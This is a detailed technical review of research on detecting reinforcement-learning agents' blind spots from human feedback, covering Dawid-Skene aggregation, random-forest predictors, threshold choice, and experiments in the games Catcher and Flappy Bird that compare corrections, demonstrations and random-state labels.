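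The training data contain one row per labelled observation, with its features, its estimated class and the algorithm's confidence in that class. Rows with higher confidence get more weight. In the example, 102 rows have the class "blind spot" with confidence 1, and 898 have the class "safe" with confidence 0.89. The weighting does little to separate weak from strong evidence here, since even ten 0s would raise the confidence only from 0.89 to 0.993. The 98 hidden blind spots are therefore included as safe observations at nearly full weight.

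To choose the forest's settings, such as the number of trees and the number of questions allowed in each, Ramakrishnan and colleagues try random combinations and test each with three-fold cross-validation. They train on two thirds of the data, test on the remaining third, and repeat until each third has been the test set. They keep the settings with the highest average F1. This score compares the forest's predictions with the *estimated* classes, so it can't reveal mistakes from the Dawid-Skene step. A forest that reproduced all 98 errors would score higher than one that classified those observations correctly.

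A simpler method, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues include as a baseline, skips the estimation of classes and trains on the raw labels. Before any correction for rarity, a forest trained this way on nine 0s and a 1 would tend to predict a value near 0.1, the share of encounters in which the agent's action was unacceptable. This value estimates how often the danger occurs rather than whether it exists. In the games described in the next section, the Dawid-Skene step usually found blind spots better than either raw labels or a majority vote.

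The extra step is of little use when there are no look-alike states. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) used corrections and demonstration mismatches to teach agents to avoid side effects of their actions. They assumed that a given action in a given state always has the same side effect, so they converted each label directly into a penalty and trained a random forest to predict penalties. For states that look alike but have side effects of different severity, they propose using the expected penalty, which weights each possible harm by its likelihood. This is close to p × L from the previous section.

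### Compensating for rarity

Because blind spots are usually rare, a forest can be right most of the time by predicting "safe" everywhere. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore oversample, repeating the blind-spot examples until the two classes are the same size.

They first set aside 30% of the data. In the example, this leaves 700 observations for training, of which about 71 are labeled "blind spot" and 629 "safe". Each blind spot must then appear about nine times to balance the classes. The repetition gives these cases more weight in training the forest, but it adds no new information.

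Oversampling also inflates the forest's probabilities. Suppose that among vehicles of a certain size and colour, one training observation in ten is a blind spot. With nine copies of each blind spot, blind spots become as common as safe observations in this group, so the forest gives a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1 (ignoring the confidence weights). If the agent asked for help whenever the probability exceeded 0.5, it would ask at many observations that are probably safe.

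### Choosing the threshold

Ramakrishnan and colleagues correct for this inflation with the threshold. They apply the forest to the held-out 30% of the data and choose the threshold at which the share of flagged observations equals the base rate from the Dawid-Skene step. With 300 observations and a base rate of 0.2, the forest flags the 60 with the highest probabilities. Because the base rate includes the estimated hidden blind spots, the forest flags 20% of observations rather than only the 10% with a confirmed error. This partly makes up for the blind spots that were labeled safe in the training data.

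The paper calls this step calibration, but a predictor is usually called calibrated when its probabilities match how often events occur, so that about 30% of the observations given a probability of 0.3 turn out to be blind spots. Matching the base rate checks only the total number of flags. Suppose that 60 of the 300 observations are blind spots. A perfect forest would flag exactly those 60, so its precision and recall would be 1. A forest that ranked observations at random would also match the base rate by flagging 60, but only about 12 of them would be blind spots, so its precision and recall would be about 0.2.

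A good ranking and a sensible threshold are enough for an agent that only needs to know where to ask. If the agent also has to weigh the penalty for an error against the penalty for a question, it needs accurate probabilities, and moving the threshold doesn't correct inflated ones. In the vehicle example, the predicted probability would still be 0.5 when it should be 0.1.

The threshold also depends on an accurate estimate of the base rate. If the estimate is too low, the threshold rises and the agent asks for help too seldom, which did considerable harm in the experiments with imperfect teachers. Even when the estimate is right, a base rate of 20% need not produce a query rate (the share of steps at which the agent asks for help) of 20%, because the base rate counts each observation once, however often it occurs. With the same predictor and threshold, a car that spends most of its day among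 large white vehicles will ask far more often than one on a quiet road.

### What happens if visible features give no clue

The random forest can predict whether a new observation is a blind spot only if, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume, blind spots correlate with features that the agent observes, such as size and colour. The correlation also has to hold where the agent works. A car that learned it in a city with white ambulances could miss yellow ambulances in another city.

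If blind spots had no connection with visible features, the agent could still use the labels to estimate the base rate and the class of each observation it had encountered, since the Dawid-Skene step doesn't use features. For any other observation, its best estimate would be the base rate. With a base rate of 0.2, asking at every new observation would catch all the blind spots with a precision of 0.2, while asking at a random fifth of them would give a precision and recall of 0.2 each. This might work well for a delivery robot on a fixed route, which meets the same observations every day, but it would give almost no help to a car in an unfamiliar city.

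Even when the assumption mostly holds, the forest may miss exceptions. If one confirmed blind spot is surrounded by similar observations that are safe, many trees will group it with its neighbours and give it a low blind-spot probability. If the corrections are reliable, the agent could avoid this by keeping a list of confirmed blind spots and asking for help at those regardless of the forest's output.

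The same assumption can guide how feedback is collected. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that side effects "do not occur at random" and group states by their features before asking a person about any of them. Their agent asks about at least one state from each group, then asks more in groups where earlier answers differed most from its predictions. In simulation, this let it learn from fewer questions. A blind-spot agent can't use this approach directly, because a person driving or supervising a car does not jump between states an algorithm has selected.

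## Game experiments with a simulated perfect teacher

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their method in two simple video games, Catcher and Flappy Bird. They trained an agent on one version of each game, which served as the simulator, and then moved it to a modified version, which served as the real world. Because both versions were programs, the researchers could calculate which observations were blind spots and check the predictor against the right answers, which nobody can do on a real road.

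### Catcher

In Catcher, fruit falls straight down at a constant speed from a random point at the top of the screen. The agent controls a paddle at the bottom, which it can move left, move right or keep still. It observes three numbers: the horizontal position of the paddle, x_p, and the horizontal and vertical positions of the fruit, x_f and y_f. In the simulator, its reward is

W − |x_p − x_f|

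where W is the width of the screen. The reward is highest directly under the fruit, so the agent learns to move under every fruit it sees.

The real version adds "bad" fruit, which falls only on the right-hand side. A fruit on that side is ordinary with probability p and bad with probability 1 − p. For a bad fruit, the reward is the distance |x_p − x_f|, so the agent should move away, with an extra penalty of 100 for being directly underneath. The agent's three input numbers don't include the type of fruit. On a screen 20 columns wide, for example, it would receive 20 directly under an ordinary fruit and −100 directly under a bad one, but its inputs would be the same in both cases.

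The agent can observe the fruit's position. Fruit on the left is always safe, but fruit on the right may not be, so the predictor can use position as the visible clue that the method requires.

### Flappy Bird

In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through the gap between an upper and a lower pipe. It can fly up or do nothing and let gravity pull the bird down. It observes five numbers: the heights of the upper pipe, the lower pipe and the bird, the bird's velocity, and the horizontal distance to the pipes. In the simulator, it receives +10 for passing a pipe, −10 for crashing and +0.1 whenever the bird is above a certain height. It therefore learns to fly high and swoop down when the gap is low.

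In the real version, some pipes are steel and others copper, and the agent can't observe the material. Steel pipes work as before. Copper pipes close to the ground can let a strong wind through, so the bird should approach them low. It receives +0.1 for staying below a set height and −100 for flying high. Flying high towards a low pipe is therefore right if the pipe is steel but incurs the −100 penalty if it is copper.

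### How the simulated teacher judged actions

To build the teacher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a second agent on the real version of each game, which included the missing feature. The teacher used this agent's Q-values to choose its demonstrations and to apply the margin δ to the first agent's actions.

The strict teacher accepted only the best action. For the lenient teacher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues set δ at the 95th percentile of the Q-value losses for all possible mistakes in Catcher, and at the 70th percentile in Flappy Bird. Out of 1,000 possible mistakes, the lenient teacher would thus object to the 50 with the largest losses in Catcher, but to 300 in Flappy Bird. The researchers chose these percentiles to give intuitive judgements, such as an objection when the paddle gets too close to a bad fruit.

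Catcher's rewards illustrate the difference between a strict and a lenient teacher. Suppose a bad fruit is eight columns from the paddle. If we count only the next reward, a step towards the fruit gives 7 and a step away gives 9, so the loss from stepping towards it is 2. If the fruit is one column away, a step towards it gives −100 and a step away gives 2, so the loss is 102. A strict teacher objects to both steps towards the fruit, while a lenient teacher might object only to the second, which puts the paddle under the fruit.

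The margin is part of the definition of a blind spot, so it also determines the correct answers used to score the predictor. In Catcher, with a strict teacher, nearly every observation of a fruit on the right should be a blind spot, because moving towards a bad fruit is never the best action. If these make up half of all observations, a predictor that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.67. With a lenient teacher, the same predictor would score lower because there are fewer blind spots. F1 scores are therefore easier to compare between kinds of feedback from the same teacher than between strict and lenient teachers.

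### Dawid-Skene against simpler methods

Before comparing the kinds of feedback, Ramakrishnan and colleagues checked whether the Dawid-Skene step was worth including. In Catcher, they compared it with a majority vote and with a predictor trained on the raw labels. They tested it on demonstrations and on comparisons at random states, because both kinds of feedback include harmless mismatches. They scored only labeled observations and gave more weight to those the agent's policy visits often. They averaged the results over 25 runs.

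With random states, Dawid-Skene did much better than majority vote or the raw labels, whether the teacher was strict or lenient. Majority vote classified most observations as safe because 0s were much more common than 1s, and the raw labels gave a poor estimate of the base rate.

With demonstrations, performance fell overall. When the teacher was strict, Dawid-Skene still did well against both the majority vote and the raw labels. With a lenient teacher, it only equalled the majority vote, though it remained much better than the raw labels. Harmless mismatches were then too common for the algorithm to filter out completely. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report similar trends in Flappy Bird. A person who demonstrates a task and tolerates small departures from their own approach resembles the lenient teacher, so Dawid-Skene may have little advantage over the majority vote in a common practical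 case.

### Which feedback found the blind spots

Ramakrishnan and colleagues then compared all five kinds of feedback in Catcher, using Dawid-Skene throughout. The table gives F1 scores for observations that appeared in the feedback ("seen") and those that did not ("unseen").

| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |
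| Demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Random states, judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |

The random-state controls did best in every case. With a strict teacher they were almost perfect, so the algorithm and the random forest could solve the problem when the labels covered the whole game. The drop from 0.994 for judged random states to 0.453 for reviewed demonstrations must therefore come mainly from the states missing from the demonstrations.

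Corrections, demonstrations and reviewed demonstrations scored nearly the same with a strict teacher. This teacher stops the agent at its first step towards a bad fruit, so corrections cover much the same states as demonstrations, and reviewing the demonstrations changes almost no labels.

With a lenient teacher the scores separate, and corrections do clearly better than either kind of demonstration. Suppose a bad fruit starts to fall some distance from the paddle. The teacher would move away from it and the agent would move towards it. The three kinds of feedback then produce different labels:

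| Position of the paddle | Corrections | Demonstrations | Reviewed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the bad fruit | 0, because the teacher tolerates the approach | 1, because the actions differ | 0, because the teacher accepts the agent's action on review |
| Close to the bad fruit | 1, because the teacher stops the agent | No label | No label |
| Directly underneath | No label | No label | No label |

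With a lenient teacher, the blind spots are close to the fruit, and only corrections produce correct labels of 1 there. Demonstrations produce 1s in the wrong place, and reviewed demonstrations produce hardly any. With a strict teacher, corrections would produce a 1 far from the fruit and no labels closer in, as demonstrations do.

The predictor can score low even on observations it has labels for, because a demonstration can cover an observation without covering the dangerous state that looks the same. The teacher moves under ordinary fruit on the right, so the data include many observations of a fruit just above the paddle. All of them come from ordinary fruit, where the teacher and the agent agree on what to do, so the labels are 0. The teacher keeps away from bad fruit, so the same observation never appears with a bad fruit. The predictor therefore learns that a fruit just overhead is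 safe. More demonstrations by this teacher would add more 0s and make the mistake look better supported.

Reviewing the demonstrations lowered F1 further, from 0.274 to 0.152 on unseen observations, even though it replaced false labels with true ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute this drop to the small number of 1s left, which made the base-rate estimate inaccurate. The false 1s in plain demonstrations had kept that estimate higher.

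With a lenient teacher, compared random states scored 0.833 on unseen observations and judged random states only 0.700, although the judged labels are more reliable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that the compared labels could do well because random sampling spreads them evenly, which lets Dawid-Skene estimate the errors, but they don't explain why these labels should do better than the judged ones. The table has no error bars, so chance may account for some of the gap.

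### Asking for help in Flappy Bird

To test whether the predictor helps the agent act, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent play the real version of each game and ask the teacher for help at the observations the predictor flagged. They compared this agent with one that never asked for help and one that asked at every step.

In the Flappy Bird results, the share of the gap recovered is the agent's improvement over never asking, divided by the improvement from always asking.

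| Feedback or rule | Strict: reward | Strict: query rate | Strict: gap recovered | Lenient: reward | Lenient: query rate | Lenient: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 12.69 | 100% | 100% | 12.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | 52% | −125.44 | 14% | 58% |
| Demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | 36% | −186.46 | 23% | 39% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | 51% | −373.46 | 5% | −17% |
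| Never ask | −318.77 | 0% | 0% | −316.17 | 0% | 0% |

With a lenient teacher, corrections improved the reward by 190.73 out of a possible 328.83, or 58%, while the agent asked at only 14% of steps. Demonstrations improved the reward less and led to more questions. The agent trained on corrections asked far fewer questions than one that always asked, but it was still far from safe. Its reward of −125 was worse than a single 100-point penalty for flying high at a copper pipe, while the agent that always asked had a positive reward.

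The smaller differences in the table may not be reliable. An agent that never asks is unaffected by the teacher's strictness, yet its two rewards differ by 2.6, so the evaluation involves a little chance. With a strict teacher, the results for demonstrations and reviewed demonstrations differ by 47 points, although the review changes almost no labels. This difference could come from the Dawid-Skene step, which treats every 1 from a reviewed demonstration as certain, or from chance in the data and training. With a lenient teacher, corrections lead demonstrations by 61 points, which is not much larger. The lenient teacher's 187-point gap between plain and reviewed demonstrations is much harder to explain in these ways.

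### Why reviewing the demonstrations backfired

In Flappy Bird, the teacher's demonstration for a copper pipe begins with the bird flying low, where the agent would have started to climb. Climbing a little at that point does no serious harm, so the lenient teacher accepts it on review and the label changes from 1 to 0. When the agent later plays by itself, it therefore climbs without asking for help and ends up high in front of a copper pipe. The demonstrations never reached this situation, so the predictor was not trained to flag it.

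Each of the teacher's judgments in this sequence is correct. The teacher uses the Q-values of the best policy, so it judges the first climb on the assumption that the agent will act well afterwards. But the agent then goes back to its own policy and climbs again. An action can therefore be acceptable for a player who knows about copper pipes but dangerous for one who doesn't.

The same thing happened in Catcher. When reviewing the agent's moves, the lenient teacher accepted those towards a distant bad fruit, so the agent approached without asking for help. By the time it was close, it was relying on labels from ordinary fruit. A strict teacher kept the early moves labelled as errors, and the agent asked for help before it came near the fruit.

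The query rates fit this explanation. In Flappy Bird, the agent trained on reviewed demonstrations asked at 25% of steps when the teacher was strict and at only 5% when the teacher was lenient. With the lenient teacher it earned 57 points less than an agent that never asked, an exception to the general statement by Ramakrishnan and colleagues that every kind of feedback did better than never asking. Their account explains why the agent flew high, but not why it would do worse by asking a few questions than by asking none. Since the strict runs differed by 47 points even though their labels were nearly identical, it is safer to conclude that reviewed demonstrations gave no benefit here than that they did harm.

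### How a poor predictor can still earn a good reward

In Catcher, plain demonstrations led to low F1 scores but good rewards. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report one run with 50,000 labels in which the predictor's F1 on unseen observations was 0.258. The agent asked the teacher for help at about 29% of steps and came fairly close to the best possible reward.

False alarms can keep the agent out of danger. The predictor flags observations of a fruit on the right while the paddle is still far away, because the teacher moved away there and the agent would have moved closer. Many of these observations are safe by the lenient teacher's standard, so the flags reduce precision. But when the agent queries the teacher, the teacher tells it to move away from a bad fruit. The agent then doesn't reach the dangerous observations close to the fruit, which the predictor would probably have missed.

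F1 can't capture this because it scores the predictor on a fixed set of observations, whereas in play, each answer from the teacher changes which observations come next. Missing a blind spot doesn't reduce the reward if earlier questions have steered the agent away from it. A respectable F1 can also still come with a poor reward, since the few blind spots that the predictor misses may be on the agent's usual path.

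This protection requires the agent to ask more questions. It also depends on where the agent starts, because early false alarms can't help an agent that begins next to a danger.

### Why corrections earned less than demonstrations in Catcher

With a lenient teacher, the model trained on corrections identified Catcher's blind spots much better than the model trained on demonstrations. The agent using it asked for help less often but earned less reward. Ramakrishnan and colleagues traced the lower reward to games that began with the paddle already close to a blind-spot region, where the teacher's interventions had provided no labels.

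To test this explanation, they let the agent play without interruption while the teacher kept labeling its actions. The resulting predictor earned considerably more reward, but collecting feedback this way would be unsafe outside a game. They then developed a safer way to fill the gap.

Demonstrations probably did better than corrections because they produced 1s across a wide area on the right, which the random forest could extend to positions nearer the bad fruit. Corrections also produced many 0s on the approach, where the lenient teacher had let the agent continue, and these would have made the predictor less likely to output 1. Missing labels close to the fruit can't alone explain the difference, because demonstrations lacked them too.

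In Flappy Bird, by contrast, corrections did better than demonstrations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the best kind of feedback depends heavily on the task. The two games suggest that demonstrations can be enough if asking early keeps the agent away from danger and answering questions takes little effort. Corrections have the advantage if the agent's own behaviour leads it towards danger from ordinary starting positions, because the teacher then labels states the agent will meet again.

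### The limits of the games

No person could match the simulated teacher, which knew the Q-value of every action, never looked away and objected without delay. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that real corrections would arrive late, so the agent would have to work out which earlier action the teacher meant. The teacher's feedback and the correct answers in the test also came from the same rule, so they could never conflict. A real teacher might object to an action labelled acceptable in the test.

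The choice of simulated teacher can affect which method appears to work best. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks while it learned. The ratio between the Q-values of the robot's action and the best action was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. A Q-value cut-off like the one in the games would therefore have predicted these interventions poorly.

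They then ranked six learning algorithms by how well each did with real people and with several simulated ones. A simulated person who stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the real people, while one who reacted to the Q-value of single actions produced a ranking that matched less closely. The progress-based model had an advantage because they had tuned it on data from real people. Their robots were also learners that often got stuck, and a person might respond differently to an agent about to make one obviously dangerous move. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that feedback types would rank in the same order with human teachers as they did in Catcher or Flappy Bird.

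Both games were also tiny. The agent observes only three or five numbers, depending on the game, so the same observation can come up often enough to collect several labels, which would rarely happen with camera images. The teacher's answers came from Q-values computed for the whole real world, which was possible because the games were so small.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues designed the games so that the danger correlated with features the agent could see. Bad fruit fell only on the right, and copper pipes caused wind only near the ground. The games show that the method can exploit a visible clue, but not how often real blind spots come with one.

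### Later comparisons

No one appears to have independently repeated the five-way comparison. The 2020 version of the work reprints the 2018 paper's F1 and reward tables unchanged, so its matching results aren't a replication.

The closest later experiments are in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022). Kamar also worked on the original study. In one simulation, the agent pushed a box to a goal and could dirty a rug on the way. In the other, it drove through a small grid of streets and could splash pedestrians by crossing a puddle at high speed. After learning the penalties for these side effects, the agents planned new routes instead of asking for help.

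Corrections again used the labels efficiently. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but giving the agent more of them didn't always reduce side effects, because they contained too few examples of bad actions and no information about the states that the teacher avoided. This agrees with the lenient results in Catcher. When some side effects were unavoidable for the box-pushing agent, however, demonstrations did as well as the other kinds of feedback. The study didn't include reviewed demonstrations, so it doesn't confirm or contradict their failure in the two games.

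Saisubramanian and colleagues also removed the features that signalled the side effects. The box-pushing agent could predict penalties only from whether it was pushing the box, not from the type of floor. The driving agent could use its speed but not the presence of puddles or pedestrians. Both agents became worse at avoiding side effects. The remaining features gave little indication of where the harm would occur, a situation the Catcher and Flappy Bird experiments were designed to avoid.

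*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving, and the best kind again varied between environments. But it used the feedback to learn a reward function, and it generated demonstrations and corrections from the same saved starting states with the same expert programs. So it can't measure the effect that mattered most in Catcher, where the teacher's and agent's paths led to different states. Anand and Saisubramanian let the agent request different kinds of feedback in different parts of the task, rather than choosing a single kind.

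## Game experiments with imperfect teachers and mixed feedback

In the first game experiments, the teacher always demonstrated the best action, and the agent had fully mastered the simulator version of the game. Neither is likely in practice, because people usually demonstrate a task well enough rather than perfectly, and developers may run out of training time. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) dropped these assumptions, first separately and then together, in Catcher, the game in which the agent can't tell bad fruit from ordinary fruit.

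To make the teacher imperfect, they had it pick at random from all the actions it considered acceptable in each state. This requires a lenient teacher, because a strict one accepts only the best action. To make the agent imperfect, they stopped its simulator training early. The results below use 50,000 labels per combination, all from plain demonstrations. Aggregation accuracy is the share of labelled observations that the Dawid-Skene step classified correctly.

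| Teacher | Agent | Aggregation accuracy | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Query rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Fully trained | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Varied | Fully trained | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Optimal | Half-trained | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Varied | Half-trained | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

With a varied teacher and a fully trained agent, the method became much better at finding blind spots, but the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. F1 on seen observations rose from 0.134 to 0.628, which is a real improvement. The accuracy of 0.929 is weaker evidence, since an algorithm that called everything safe would also score well if blind spots were rare. Smaller differences in F1 are less reliable, because what appears to be the same set-up, demonstrations by a lenient teacher, scored 0.134 on seen observations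 here and 0.209 in the earlier comparison of feedback types.

### Why varied demonstrations are easier to sort

An optimal teacher produces two kinds of safe observation. On the left of the screen, where all fruit is ordinary, the teacher and the agent always agree. On the right, observations of a distant fruit are safe by a lenient teacher's standard, but the agent's actions still sometimes differ from the optimal teacher's because the agent moves towards bad fruit.

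Dawid-Skene sorts observations into two groups, and these labels divide most clearly between observations with no mismatches and observations with some. It therefore groups the safe observations on the right with the blind spots. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024), a paper on estimating people's ability from their answers, notes that Dawid-Skene assumes all items are of the same type, an assumption that the safe observations in Catcher break.

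A varied teacher makes mismatch rates more alike across safe observations. Suppose it accepts all three moves (left, right and stay) in every safe observation and picks one at random. It then matches the agent's move a third of the time, so 67% of labels are mismatches, whichever side the fruit is on. Close to a bad fruit, the agent's move is unacceptable, so the teacher never makes it and every label is a mismatch. If half the fruit seen at that position is bad, the share of mismatches there is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 67% ≈ 83%.

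| Observation | Mismatches, optimal teacher | Mismatches, varied teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit on the left (safe) | 0% | 67% |
| Fruit on the right, far away (safe) | 50% | 67% |
| Fruit on the right, close (blind spot) | 50% or less | 83% |

The optimal teacher's figure for blind spots is "50% or less" because this teacher avoids bad fruit and so rarely produces a label next to one. With these numbers, no algorithm could separate the second row from the third using the optimal teacher's labels. The varied teacher's labels make this possible if there are enough of them. With 10 labels per observation, about 30% of safe observations would have eight or more mismatches, while 22% of blind spots would have fewer than eight. With 100 labels, a cut-off of 76 mismatches would misclassify only about 3% of safe observations and 2% of blind spots. Similarly, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that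 aggregation was less accurate for the varied teacher than for the optimal one when there were few labels, and became more accurate than for the optimal one only as the number of labels grew.

State coverage may also have helped. A teacher that picks any acceptable move will sometimes drift towards a bad fruit until the next step would be unacceptable, so its demonstrations probably include more states near bad fruit. The experiment changed the mix of labels and the states visited at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

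It is also uncertain whether human demonstrations would have the same advantage, because people have habits. A driver who always brakes a little late will deviate from the best action in the same places every time. This could recreate two kinds of safe observation, one with frequent mismatches and one with few. Demonstrations from several people with different habits would come closer to the random teacher in the experiment.

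### A good ranking with a bad threshold

To see whether the predictor or its threshold caused the low reward, Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of blind spots that the predictor flags against the share of safe observations that it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen blind spot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe observation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The area was 0.6 with optimal demonstrations and 0.96 with varied ones.

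A score of 0.96 can accompany a poor reward because the score depends only on the order of the probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the score unchanged, but doctors who followed the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

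In Catcher, the predictor ranked observations well, but its threshold was too high. The method sets the threshold so that the share of flagged observations matches the base rate estimated by Dawid-Skene, and with varied demonstrations that estimate was too low. For example, if 200 of 1,000 observations are blind spots but the estimated base rate is 5%, the predictor flags only the 50 observations with the highest probabilities, so even with a perfect ranking it misses 150 blind spots.

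As the number of labels grew, Dawid-Skene's classifications became more certain, but its estimate of the base rate was still too low, and the agent's reward declined. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead gave the method the true base rate, varied demonstrations led to much more reward than optimal ones. The threshold was therefore the main problem, though a real agent would not have access to the true base rate.

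The underestimate may come from blind spots where danger is rare. In the example above, if only 10% of the fruit seen at a position is bad, the share of mismatches is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 67% ≈ 70%. This is so close to the 67% for safe observations that Dawid-Skene would probably count the position as safe.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose splitting the label budget between optimal and varied demonstrations. In their test, 33% of the agent's labels came from optimal demonstrations, which it used only to estimate the base rate. The other 67% came from varied demonstrations, which it used to work out which observations were likely to be blind spots. This agent earned much more reward than one given only varied demonstrations.

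The remedy works in part because the base rate from optimal demonstrations is also inaccurate, but too high. Dawid-Skene counts many safe observations on the right as blind spots, which raises the estimate and lowers the threshold. The varied demonstrations help rank the real blind spots near the top, so the extra flags catch many that the agent would otherwise miss. The same remedy would not help in a task where optimal demonstrations led to an underestimate.

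Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from several imperfect tests, without knowing who has it. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, found in simulations that these estimates can be severely biased, a particular concern when the disease is rare. It recommends establishing the true status of some patients, and found that doing so for even 20% of them helped. The closest equivalent for blind spots would be to have a teacher judge the agent's actions directly for a sample of observations.

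The method could also set its threshold by weighing errors against needless questions instead of using the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this approach for medical models. For the ovarian cancer model, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. A blind-spot predictor's probabilities would first need to be corrected because oversampling inflates them.

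### Why a half-trained agent earned more

A half-trained agent with an optimal teacher earned the highest reward in the table, 53.9, but had the lowest aggregation accuracy of the four, 0.388. The agent played badly in many safe observations, so it disagreed with the teacher there every time, and those observations never received a 0. Dawid-Skene separated the observations that had only mismatches from all the others, and overestimated the base rate. The agent then asked for help at 51% of steps, so the teacher chose about half the actions.

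A quirk of Catcher also contributed. A fully trained agent moves towards every fruit, including the bad ones. A half-trained agent sometimes stays still or moves the wrong way, which loses reward with ordinary fruit but helps with bad fruit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that, without asking for help, a half-trained agent therefore earns more than a fully trained one, which they call an artifact of the game.

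Because the agents' starting points differ, comparing 53.9 with 44.9 doesn't measure how much the blind-spot predictor helped each agent. The comparison also doesn't justify stopping training early, since in a car, poor driving skills would rarely cancel out a failure to notice ambulances.

### Relaxing both assumptions

Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that performance was better when they relaxed both assumptions than when they relaxed only one. In their table, this is fully true only of aggregation accuracy, which was 0.944 with both relaxed, compared with 0.929 and 0.388 with only one relaxed.

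On seen observations, the combination had an F1 of 0.481, better than the half-trained agent with an optimal teacher (0.333) but worse than the fully trained agent with a varied teacher (0.628). On unseen observations, its F1 of 0.295 was slightly below the first (0.332) and further below the second (0.396). Its reward of 17.7 was better than the first's −9.7 but far below the second's 53.9.

The paper's explanation doesn't fit the table either. According to the paper, a half-trained agent raises the estimated base rate, which leads to "a conservative agent that queries much more frequently" and so earns more. But with both assumptions relaxed, the agent asked at only 9% of steps, the lowest rate of the four, and its reward declined as the number of labels grew. It earned more than the fully trained agent with the same kind of teacher while asking less often, so extra questions can't explain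 the higher reward. A more plausible reason is that the half-trained agent sometimes misses bad fruit by accident.

The abstract states more broadly that relaxing the assumptions "helped our models to perform better". Aggregation accuracy and both F1 scores were higher than in the original set-up with an optimal teacher and a fully trained agent. But reward fell from 44.9 to 17.7, though the agent also asked less than a third as many questions.

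### Carrying corrections forward

The other experiments in the 2020 paper address states that the feedback never reached. For corrections, these are the states beyond the point where the teacher steps in. Ramakrishnan and colleagues fill in the missing labels by predicting where the agent would have gone.

The agent collects corrections as usual and uses the same data to estimate a transition model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Each time the teacher objects, the agent uses the model to predict its next few observations and labels those 1 as well. Suppose the teacher stops the paddle when a bad fruit is two columns to its right. If the agent had continued, the fruit would have been one column away after one step and directly overhead after two. The agent labels both of these observations 1, although it never came that close to a bad fruit.

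The agent can learn these movements safely because it often moves under ordinary fruit, which looks the same to it as bad fruit and falls in the same way. This would not work if the hidden feature changed how things move. For example, a car that can't detect ice would learn its stopping distance mostly from dry roads and wrongly predict that it would stop in time on ice. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest using the simulator's dynamics when real-world data are scarce, but those dynamics could be wrong for the same reason.

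In Catcher, the agent with carried-forward labels performed about as well as the one trained on unsafe, uninterrupted play. In Flappy Bird, the extra labels brought the reward closer to that of an agent that always asks.

Some of the predicted observations may be safe. Suppose a teacher stops a car before a crossing because of a child the car can't detect. If the agent carries the label too far, it also labels the empty road beyond the crossing, where driving on is fine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a few such errors because they make the agent only slightly more cautious. But with corrections, Dawid-Skene normally treats a single 1 as proof of a blind spot. If the method treats carried-forward labels the same way, one bad prediction is enough to mark a safe observation as a certain blind spot. The researchers also suggest weakening labels with distance, which would suit guesses better.

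Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, studied how far to carry a correction. Their agent learns a better policy rather than a blind-spot predictor. When a teacher intervenes, it assumes that the teacher would prefer the same correction to the agent's action in each of the next L predicted states. Under some technical conditions, they bound the difference in expected return between the human's policy π_h and the agent's policy π_n:

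J(π_h) − J(π_n) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

The O means the difference is at most a constant times the bracketed expression. The first term includes the training error ε and δ_pref, which measures how far the carried-forward preferences are from what the human would have wanted in those states. The last term, δ_dist, measures how much the labeled states differ from the states the agent visits. A larger L reduces δ_dist by covering more states but increases δ_pref, because an old correction becomes less appropriate as the situation changes.

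In a driving simulator, success peaked with a prediction horizon of L = 4, or 0.4 seconds, and declined with longer horizons. With a simulated teacher and 10,000 steps of training, the agent succeeded in 81% of test drives, compared with 42% when it learned from the teacher's actions but not the predicted states. When Cai and colleagues added random errors of up to 25% to the predicted driving states, their method still did better than the alternatives they tested.

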